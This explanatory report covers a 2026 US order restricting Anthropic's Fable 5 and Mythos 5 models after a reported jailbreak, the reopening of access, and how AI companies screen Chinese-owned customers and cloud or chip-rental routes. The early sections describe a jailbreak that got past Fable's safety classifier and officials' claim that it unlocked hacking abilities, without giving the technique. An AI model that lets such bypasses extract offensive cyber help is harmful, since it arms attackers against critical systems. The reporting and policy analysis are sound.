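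Sacks gave the administration's side on the record in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls only after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. There, Sacks says that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true, so even this account is partly second-hand.

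Senior White House officials, again unnamed, told Politico that the controls were a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. An official said Anthropic had said that Amodei couldn't be reached that Friday because he was at a wellness retreat, but the Anthropic source said there was no retreat.

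The dispute over whether Amodei "refused" may be partly a misunderstanding. Anthropic says it told officials that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Officials who had just asked for the model to be taken down could easily have understood that as a refusal.

On the technical question, the evidence supports Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison used models that outsiders can also test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's report that Anthropic had given her and told Axios on the record that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had done the kind of defensive work the model is meant to help with. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards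 and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Administration officials described a much worse problem to Fox Business, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable. That would have justified alarm, because Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. But Fox Business gives no evidence beyond the officials' word, and their claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported view.

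One official gave Axios a different reason for the order, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks. On this account, a better classifier would not have been enough to end the restrictions. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, two days before the deadline Trump's executive order had set for agencies to take several steps on cyber defence. The timing is consistent with the official's account, but it may be a coincidence.

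### The reported China link

Officials may also have been worried about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised the matter. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out.

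A break-in was plausible because outsiders had reached Mythos without permission in April by using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. But Wired's unnamed sources, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, later said the order followed a dispute over SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, which Anthropic had given access to Mythos. US officials alleged that the carrier had ties to China.

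SK Telecom itself does very little business in China, where it earned about $1.9 million in 2024 and employed seven people, according to Tom's Hardware. US officials were concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. Anthropic had added SK Telecom to Project Glasswing in early June. It revoked the access immediately when the White House asked, before officials had threatened export controls.

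The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* summarises a similar Washington Post story, based on two anonymous White House officials. Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for the government to approve, then added 50 more without promptly telling anyone. Officials found a Korean carrier while checking the extra names. South Korea's three big carriers all denied being involved.

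If SK Telecom was the "China-linked group", then Anthropic had knowingly given it access as a customer, and the government disliked who owned it. Anthropic had removed that customer before the order, so the problem can't explain a ban on every foreigner in the world, though it may explain why officials were so quick to distrust the company a few days later. The Post's sources said the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, which would mean since before Fable went on sale. Most likely, the jailbreak triggered a decision that some officials were already inclined to make, but the evidence for this comes from a handful of unnamed sources.

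### What customers could do

The obvious response for most customers was to use another model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Programmers could often switch by changing the model name in their software and accepting weaker results. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* says Fable had been on sale for "a little over three days", so few people had probably built much on it.

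Some businesses buy AI through a service that offers models from several developers under one account, which makes switching easier because they don't need a new contract or payment method. But these services couldn't restore access to Fable, because Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms all had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it. A customer with access to all three platforms was no better able to use Fable than one with a direct subscription.

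Analysts expected the order to make customers spread their business across several providers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* quoted Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who wrote that "you can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington, thought the risk of another shutdown was a big advantage for open models, which would include Chinese ones. Using several providers is sensible, but both men were commenting within days of the order, and neither offered figures on customers who had moved. A small business that already used several models faced a weekend of disruption at most, while one that relied on Fable had to return to the models it had used the week before.

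### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company, sued over the order in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225. The company makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases. It depends on Anthropic's models, and its Canadian staff are software developers. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it in the meantime.

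Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that AI was advancing too fast for a company ever to recover the competitive ground it lost during a suspension.

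"Existential" is a strong word for losing a model that had been on sale for three days, especially when Opus 4.8 was still available. The argument about competition is also weaker because every rival that used Fable lost it the same evening, so Legion fell behind only those getting better results from another company's model.

Legion would have had a stronger case if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because its Canadian developers would then have lost Fable while competitors with all-American teams kept it. Legion avoided this disadvantage because the shutdown affected everyone. A more precise order could therefore have been worse for small companies with a few foreign staff.

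Anthropic was not a party to the suit. The company was in the middle of negotiations with the government, and when asked about the suit, it said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter. It was already fighting the government in two other courts over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) but mentions no ruling on whether Commerce had exceeded its powers. Diana Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left that question unanswered. A company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once a short-lived injury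 ends, and the government can end such a case at any time by lifting the order.

### How access came back

Lutnick made the first exception on 26 June, two weeks after the order. It applied to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. According to Mayer Brown, he exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

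| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, wherever Anthropic sells its services | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Selected US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public again | The same US organisations, with others to follow |

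The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes more sense if the danger lay in not knowing who was using the models than if it lay in what the models could do. Officials could review and approve a list of Mythos customers. Nobody could do that for Fable, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The exemption for foreign staff also shows how unworkable the nationality rule was, since even the most trusted American organisations apparently couldn't use Mythos without the exemption.

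On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him explaining that the Bureau of Industry and Security had evaluated the risks of diversion "now presented" by the models. Anthropic began restoring Fable the next day through its own apps and API, and the cloud platforms followed.

According to DW, Lutnick said in a letter seen by Reuters that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security problems. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

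Anthropic published four broader commitments on the same day:

- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and share any new safeguards for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for the government's work.
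- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for frontier models.

These promises are more about future models than about Fable. Anthropic acknowledges that some of them continue work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The published versions include no deadlines or penalties. Anthropic seems to have got its models back in exchange for one classifier, some computing power and a closer relationship with the government, which it mostly wanted anyway.

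The government kept some informal influence over access to Mythos. As of 30 June, nobody needed a licence to give foreigners access to the model, but Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get it back. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

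### Has a repeatable process followed?

When the controls ended, the government and developers still had no repeatable process for releasing new models, though everyone involved said they wanted one. On 26 June OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". Four days later Anthropic was still asking for rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

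Meanwhile, an informal practice had emerged. The day after the order, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare to cross the White House. OpenAI's limited release fits that description quite well. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of Congress called the order a "significant new application" of export controls that raised questions for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

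The framework in Trump's executive order was due by 1 August. The order covers testing a model, showing it to the government and choosing early partners, all before release. Even a finished framework would leave a large gap, because the order has no procedure for deciding how to respond when somebody finds a jailbreak in a model already on sale, as happened in June. It is also voluntary, so it would not stop Commerce from sending another letter.

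Anthropic has proposed filling part of that gap with a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same.

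A shared scale would at least have given the two sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, but it might not have changed the result. Sacks thought a bypass was serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon. A low score for what one group of researchers happened to get out of the model is unlikely to reassure someone who believes that.

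## How do AI companies decide which Chinese customers to refuse?

Since the Commerce Department withdrew its June order, American AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which Chinese customers to refuse. Anthropic turns away any company under Chinese control, wherever it operates. OpenAI and Google give more weight to the customer's location. In July 2026 both confirmed that they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three companies that the Pentagon accuses of ties to the Chinese military.

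### Location, incorporation and ownership

A customer can be Chinese in several ways. Its staff may work in China, it may be registered or headquartered there, or Chinese owners may control it from a distance. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all run their businesses from mainland China, but their parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a seller that checked only the place of registration would not identify them as Chinese.

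OpenAI's published rule depends on where the customer is and doesn't mention who owns it. OpenAI treats any place missing from its list of supported countries as unsupported. The list doesn't follow American foreign policy very closely. Afghanistan and the Central African Republic are on it, though Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* lists neither.

According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic refuses people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one, employees of those companies even if they work elsewhere, and companies in which people or organisations from such regions hold a controlling stake. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) adds companies headquartered in an unsupported region, which covers those run from China but registered in the Cayman Islands.

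Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make these rules part of every business customer's contract and extend them to the customer's own users. So an American bank would presumably breach its Claude contract if staff in its Shanghai office used the account.

In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza compared the May and November versions of the regional policy and found them identical. The confusion arose because Anthropic had mentioned the policy when it announced changes to its separate rules on how people may use Claude. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of those changes as clarifications.

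Google told the Financial Times that it offers its AI tools in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under policies that forbid distillation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* suggests that OpenAI also sells in Hong Kong, but Hong Kong is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries and territories, so probably only Google does.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
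|---|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Must be in a listed country. China is not listed. | Must be in a listed country. Mainland China and Hong Kong are not listed. | Offers its AI tools in markets that include Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Where the company has its registration or headquarters | Refuses companies from unsupported regions, and their employees abroad | Accepts some Chinese companies when they use its models in supported countries | Accepts Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
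| Who owns the company | Refuses companies that owners in unsupported regions control or hold a majority of | Accepts some Chinese-owned companies where it can enforce safeguards | Chinese ownership did not stop it from supplying units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent |

The differences matter most for people outside China. A Dutch engineer who works from Amsterdam for a company registered in Shanghai can't use Claude for her job but may be able to use ChatGPT. Meduza's summary leaves it unclear whether she could use Claude at home on a personal account.

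### Anthropic's ownership rule

Until September 2025, Anthropic also restricted access mainly by location, so a Chinese group could set up a company in Singapore and sign up as a Singaporean customer. Anthropic complained that companies from restricted regions kept gaining access this way. Its ownership rule closed this route by excluding companies under Chinese control, including any "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

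Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad would find this pressure hard to resist, whatever its staff wanted. Anthropic worried that such subsidiaries would use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military, and would distil its models to compete with American and allied technology companies.

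The argument about legal pressure is reasonable, but it applies to some customers much more than others. Beijing can't force a subsidiary to hand over Claude, because the subsidiary never has the weights. It can demand Claude's saved answers and whatever the subsidiary has built with them. A Chinese-owned maker of surveillance software might have something valuable to hand over, but a Chinese-owned hotel in Bangkok that uses Claude to answer booking questions probably wouldn't. Anthropic's rule excludes both. Anthropic could reply that it can't investigate what every customer does, and that ownership is easier to look up than intentions.

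The worry about competitors is partly commercial, although Anthropic presents it as a matter of national interest. But the company also expected the rule to reduce its revenue. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the effect would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". That is a few percent of the annual revenue rate of more than $5 billion that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier. The rule also matched what Dario Amodei was asking governments to do. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that he had publicly called for technological sanctions on China.

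Anthropic also expected to lose some of the business to competitors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. That weakens the security case for acting alone. If a Chinese-owned company in Singapore switches from Claude to a similar OpenAI model, the Chinese government can demand much the same things from it as before. The rule still protects Claude from distillation by these customers, to the extent that Anthropic can enforce it.

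### When does a subsidiary count as Chinese?

Ownership rules get complicated when companies own other companies. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60 percent of a company in Singapore, which owns 80 percent of a company in Malaysia. Local investors with no ties to China own the rest of both.

Anthropic would clearly refuse the Singapore company, because a company headquartered in China owns more than half of it. Whether Anthropic would refuse the Malaysian company depends on how one measures indirect ownership.

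One way is to multiply the shares. The parent's interest in the Malaysian company is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, or 48 percent, so by this measure the Malaysian company is not majority Chinese-owned. If the Malaysian company paid out $100 in dividends, the Singapore company would get $80, and if it passed all of that on to its shareholders, the Chinese parent would get $48.

The other way is to ask who controls each company in turn. With 60 percent of the votes, the parent can normally choose the Singapore company's board, which casts 80 percent of the votes in the Malaysian company. The parent can therefore decide anything there that requires a simple majority, even though other investors would receive more than half of the money.

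Anthropic's wording covers both ownership and control. If "indirectly" refers to the multiplied share, the Malaysian company is just below the 50 percent threshold. But the word "includes" before the threshold makes it an example of Chinese control, not a full definition. The parent controls the Malaysian company, so Anthropic would most likely refuse it. A rule based only on multiplied shares would miss many large corporate groups. A parent that holds 51 percent at each of four levels has less than 7 percent of the bottom company's profits but still controls it.

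A control test also has difficult cases. A Chinese founder might hold 30 percent of a company's shares but 70 percent of the votes, and so control it without majority ownership. Two unrelated Chinese companies might each own 30 percent of a business that neither controls alone. Anthropic's threshold refers to "companies" in the plural, so their combined 60 percent stake probably excludes the business.

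It is also unclear when an individual owner counts as Chinese. Meduza says Anthropic's policy covers owners "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes says it covers people and organisations "there". Someone born in Wuhan who has run a company in Singapore for twenty years fits the first description but not the second.

BIS adopted its own ownership rule at the end of September 2025, a few weeks after Anthropic did. Its Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS followed the Treasury Department's practice in sanctions cases of applying the 50 percent test to each link in the ownership chain, without multiplying the percentages. If the Chinese parent in the example were on the Entity List, the restrictions would reach the Singapore company, and they would also reach the Malaysian company because the Singapore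 company owns 80 percent of it.

The BIS rule is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it covers a joint venture in which a company on a government list owns exactly half. Anthropic's threshold is more than half, although its general wording about control might still cover such a venture. In other respects the BIS rule is much narrower. It applies only if the parent is listed, whereas Anthropic excludes the subsidiaries of every Chinese company. It also covers only exports, and remote use of a model probably doesn't count as one. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Without an extension, the rule was due to apply again after 9 November 2026.

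### The Singapore subsidiaries

The Financial Times found in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026), OpenAI and Google confirmed this. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of working with the Chinese military. The list mainly affects what the Pentagon can buy and doesn't stop American companies from selling AI services to the companies on it. Alibaba disputes the accusation and has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

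The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that the sales were lawful because export controls target particular entities and places, and Singapore isn't one of those places. This is true, but it makes Singapore sound more legally important than it is. If remote use isn't an export, OpenAI could probably also sell to Alibaba's head office in Hangzhou without breaking US export law. Microsoft already sells OpenAI's models to companies in mainland China. OpenAI's own policy keeps it from doing the same, and the Singapore subsidiaries met that policy because they were in a supported country.

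The Next Web and Il Sole 24 Ore also report that US rules blocked access to a few of the most advanced models, including GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. By then the Commerce Department had already lifted its controls on Mythos and Fable. OpenAI had limited the release of its newest models at the government's request, not under a legal ban.

OpenAI defended the sales by saying, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It told the newspaper that it allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its services in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. Google pointed to its ban on distillation and said that restrictions based on geography can't stop a determined user.

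OpenAI's argument is partly convincing. When an Alibaba subsidiary buys access in its own name, OpenAI knows whose use to monitor and whose account to close. If OpenAI refused, the same engineers might go to a relay, and OpenAI would see only the relay's account. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users in June over suspected distillation. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, it told the newspaper only after reporters got in touch. The suspension suggests that monitoring can work, but also that a customer can do some damage before anyone notices.

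Google's defence is weaker. Determined users can get around a location check, but that is a reason to check ownership as well, and it hardly justifies selling to subsidiaries whose ownership Google already knows.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the most advanced models should be off limits to Chinese companies wherever they log in. A subsidiary in Singapore can send a model's answers to its parent company in Hangzhou in less than a second, so the account's location does little to determine who benefits. This is a serious problem with a customer like Alibaba, which could use a competitor's answers to improve its own Qwen models, but less of one with a small Chinese-owned retailer in Singapore.

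How much harm the sales did depends on how the subsidiaries used the models. Customer service for shoppers in Southeast Asia would give the parent companies little help in building AI, while large-scale coding for their AI teams could help them a lot. The accounts of the investigation by The Next Web and Il Sole 24 Ore include no figures on the subsidiaries' purchases or uses of the models. The finding shows that location rules leave a large opening for Chinese companies, but it doesn't show how much those companies gained from it.

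### Anthropic's enforcement in July 2026

Anthropic had a stricter rule than OpenAI and Google but was struggling to enforce it. In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were using Anthropic's products despite the ban. They included the payments company Ant Financial, which had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

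Different Chinese companies had got around the Claude restrictions in different ways. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) mentions overseas entities and cloud services, and names ByteDance as well as Ant. *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (Free Press Journal) adds virtual private networks and account workarounds.

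Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing rule-breaking accounts worldwide. It didn't need a new rule because it had excluded these companies ten months earlier. It also acknowledged that the restrictions were hard to enforce, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. These reports don't include the number of accounts it closed or of users who later came back by another route, so it's hard to tell how much difference the crackdown made.

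In the two stories from July, OpenAI and Google knew they were selling to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, while Anthropic had Chinese users it didn't want and, in many cases, presumably hadn't identified. A strict rule with weak checks can leave a company knowing less about its Chinese customers than a looser rule would.

### What can a company check?

The easiest check is on location, because a company can automatically screen the network address of every request. This stops people who don't try to hide their location, but it misses anyone who connects through a server in another country. It also doesn't show who owns the user's employer.

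OpenAI also blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country. This check is harder to evade than one based on network address, because a foreign bank card generally takes more effort to get. But it can block people who live in a supported country, such as a Chinese student in Toronto who still pays with a card from her bank in China. It also does not stop a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary from paying through a Singapore bank account.

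Anthropic began checking some users' identities in April 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that the company may ask for a government document and a selfie, for instance after someone connects from an unsupported region or resells access without permission. If the check works, it shows that the account holder matches the document. This makes it harder for one operator to run thousands of accounts, because each checked account needs a real person with a genuine document.

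A passport is poor evidence of whether someone meets Anthropic's rules, because it shows citizenship and the rules are about location, employers and owners. A Chinese citizen who works for a New Zealand company in Auckland should be eligible, while an American who works for ByteDance in California should not be, at least for work. A company that relied on passports alone would refuse the first person and accept the second.

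Ownership checks come closest to what Anthropic wants to know, but they take the most work. Company registers often list shareholders, which may be enough for a small business with one owner. For the Malaysian company in the example, Anthropic would need reliable shareholder records from two countries and the location of the parent's head office. Some jurisdictions keep shareholders' names private, some shareholders hold shares on behalf of other people, and a company can change hands after the check. Sellers are unlikely to do all this for a $20-a-month subscription. The check also misses employees who use personal accounts for work, because their employer never appears as a customer.

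Companies can combine these checks and look for mismatches. A Singapore company that pays from Singapore but whose users all appear to be in Hangzhou probably deserves a closer look. OpenAI has also moved some of the screening to intermediaries. Since 20 November 2026 it has required approval for services that connect their own users directly to its models, and those services must investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes.

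### Mistaken refusals

Every check also blocks some people whom the rules allow. OpenAI's *I'm traveling to a different country and I can't access ChatGPT* says that people in supported countries sometimes get an error message saying they are in an unsupported one, for example after using their device on a trip. OpenAI suggests troubleshooting steps, but customers who remain locked out and pay OpenAI directly may have to ask its support staff to cancel their subscription.

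In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that it closed the accounts because of nationality.

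EconoTimes describes a user whose Chinese passport Anthropic accepted before revoking access. Another user with a Chinese passport passed a review on 31 October, then lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others showed Chinese passports and kept using Claude, so the closures probably also depended on something other than citizenship, such as past connections or signs of resale, although inconsistent reviewing could also explain the pattern.

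It's hard to know how many of these closures were mistakes. People who had resold access or connected from Moscow are unlikely to say so when they complain. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

If few customers are ineligible, even a fairly accurate check can refuse more legitimate customers than ineligible ones. Suppose a company has a million customers, of whom 1 percent are ineligible. A check that catches 90 percent of the ineligible customers would correctly refuse 9,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 2 percent of everyone else, it would refuse 19,800 legitimate customers, more than twice as many. Companies can reduce this problem by checking only accounts that already look suspicious, as Anthropic seems to do. But if they treat a Chinese card or a trip to Shanghai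 as suspicious, most of the customers they wrongly refuse will be Chinese people living abroad.

A mistaken refusal is also hard to soften. For suspected misuse, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows warnings and slower service as well as closing the account, but the milder measures make less sense when the question is whether someone may be a customer at all. Some users in EconoTimes' report had been paying for a year or more, and others lost access to Claude Code in the middle of their work. A few tried to provide a second document but couldn't correct the document type they had selected, or found that the support pages kept leading them back to where they started.

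A large business in this position can usually call someone at the AI company and send its shareholder records, while a freelancer can only fill in a support form. If she just uses a chatbot, she can switch to OpenAI or Google and lose a few days and perhaps the rest of her subscription. But her customers may also lose service if she has built a product on Claude and has to prove where she lives.

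## How do cloud platforms affect who can reach a model?

A cloud platform signs up its own customers, so it can sell a model to companies that the model's developer turns away. OpenAI won't open an account for a company in Beijing, but Microsoft will sell that company OpenAI's models. Cloud companies also rent out chips, and a customer that rents enough of them can train its own model instead of relying on someone else's. Until November 2026, US export rules mostly did not restrict these rentals.

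### Models, software and rented chips

Suppose a Chinese games company's subsidiary in Singapore uses a model on a cloud platform to translate the dialogue in its games. The subsidiary's contract would be with the platform, which would know its name, payment details and server addresses. The model's developer might learn very little about the subsidiary, but would still have some control over access. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, the cloud platforms couldn't offer it either.

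The subsidiary could also buy translation software with a model built in. Its contract would then be with the software company, and the platform and the developer would see only the software company's account. To refuse the subsidiary, the developer would have to ask the software company to do it or cut off the product for everyone. Anthropic's regional rules also cover its customers' users, but Anthropic depends on those customers to apply them.

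The approval requirement EconoTimes described for intermediaries presumably covers a programming tool that lets users choose among OpenAI models, but it might not cover a translation program that writes all the prompts itself.

The subsidiary could instead rent chips and run an open-weight model on them without involving the model's developer. The data centre's operator would know who the tenant was and how many chips it used, but operators don't usually inspect what their tenants compute.

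| | Who signs the customer's contract | Who sees the customer | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model on a cloud platform | The platform, sometimes with the developer's terms attached | The platform. The developer depends on what the platform passes on. | The platform can close one account. The developer can withdraw the model from the whole platform. |
| Software with a model built in | The software company | The software company. The platform and the developer see only its account. | The software company can close one account. The platform or the developer can cut off the whole product. |
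| Rented chips | The data-centre operator, or a reseller of its capacity | The operator sees the tenant and how much it uses, but usually not the work itself. | The operator. The chips' exporter can only refuse to send more. |

### Whose rules apply on a cloud platform?

Microsoft decides for itself where to sell OpenAI's models and isn't bound by OpenAI's list of supported countries. Chinese ownership doesn't disqualify a customer, as Microsoft's sales to ByteDance show.

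Anthropic's ownership rule also applies when companies buy Claude through third-party cloud providers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, but none should sell it to a company under Chinese control. So if the games company's subsidiary has an Azure account, it can probably use that account for OpenAI's models but not for Claude.

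Google develops its Gemini models and offers them on its own cloud platform, so no other developer's rules limit who can use them. It supplies its own AI tools to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups, but should refuse them Claude because Anthropic sets the access rules for that model.

A rule like Anthropic's is awkward to enforce on another company's platform. The platform holds the customer's records and may earn a lot from that customer in other ways. If Microsoft refuses to sell Claude to a Chinese-owned company that also rents storage and buys OpenAI's models, it risks annoying a large customer to protect Anthropic's policy. Microsoft may still refuse, since it wants to keep selling Claude, but it has less reason than Anthropic to check carefully who owns a customer.

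### How staff at Ant and ByteDance reached Claude

The July 2026 Financial Times investigation into Chinese use of Claude described several different arrangements, only some of which involved a cloud platform.

People familiar with the matter said Ant, the payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts. According to *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, OODA Loop's summary of the report, staff opened them through Ant's intranet, which is connected to its Singapore entity. If the accounts were in that entity's name, Anthropic had a business customer in a supported country, which would have been enough for access before September 2025 but isn't under the ownership rule.

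ByteDance's engineers bought their own Claude subscriptions. Now Finance's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026) reports that five employees told a newspaper that ByteDance doesn't itself help anyone get Claude, but that this year it began reimbursing engineers who pay for it. According to Free Press Journal, the engineers connected through virtual private networks. Reimbursement seems like a form of help, but because the engineers buy the subscriptions themselves, Anthropic's records show only individuals with ordinary subscriptions, not ByteDance.

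Other companies, not named in the summaries of the investigation, reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries with accounts on cloud platforms, including Microsoft's Azure. For the Azure accounts, Anthropic depended on Microsoft to notice who owned the customer.

All of these details come from anonymous sources. Anthropic responded on the record, but its quoted statement covers only its policy and doesn't mention Ant or ByteDance. The company repeated that it prohibits access from China and said it works with its partners to find and ban accounts that break the rules. It also called itself "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to PRC-controlled companies", according to The News International. OpenAI and Google confirmed the same month that they sell to Chinese groups' Singapore subsidiaries, which lends some support to that claim. Neither Free Press Journal nor The News International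 carries a reply from Ant, ByteDance or Microsoft.

The ByteDance account is probably better supported than the Ant account, since five employees described the same reimbursement scheme. None of the summaries gives the number of sources for the Ant account, or the number of employees who used Claude at either company. Even if the sources are right about everything, the number of users could range from a few dozen engineers to most of a programming department.

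These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. That fits the law on exports, which probably doesn't cover remote use of a model. The most Anthropic could do to the users was close their accounts.

Each arrangement needs a different check. Anthropic could probably have found Ant's accounts by looking up who owned the Singapore company, because Ant is well known. An ownership check wouldn't catch a ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription. Anthropic also looks at clues such as the time zone on a user's computer, according to Free Press Journal. That could expose an engineer in Beijing who appears to connect from California. It's less useful for telling a user in Hangzhou from one in Singapore, because China and Singapore keep the same time.

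### Training abroad on rented chips

An AI laboratory can gain more from rented chips than from a Claude account, because it can keep the model it trains on them. BIS requires a licence for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, as it repeated in guidance on 31 May 2026, but this didn't stop a Malaysian or Singaporean company from buying the same chips and renting them to a Chinese one. Under BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing, such rentals were lawful until November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

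In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and bring it back to China. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

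The May 2026 guidance did little to interrupt this. Under it, legitimate data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), and that notice came less than six months later.

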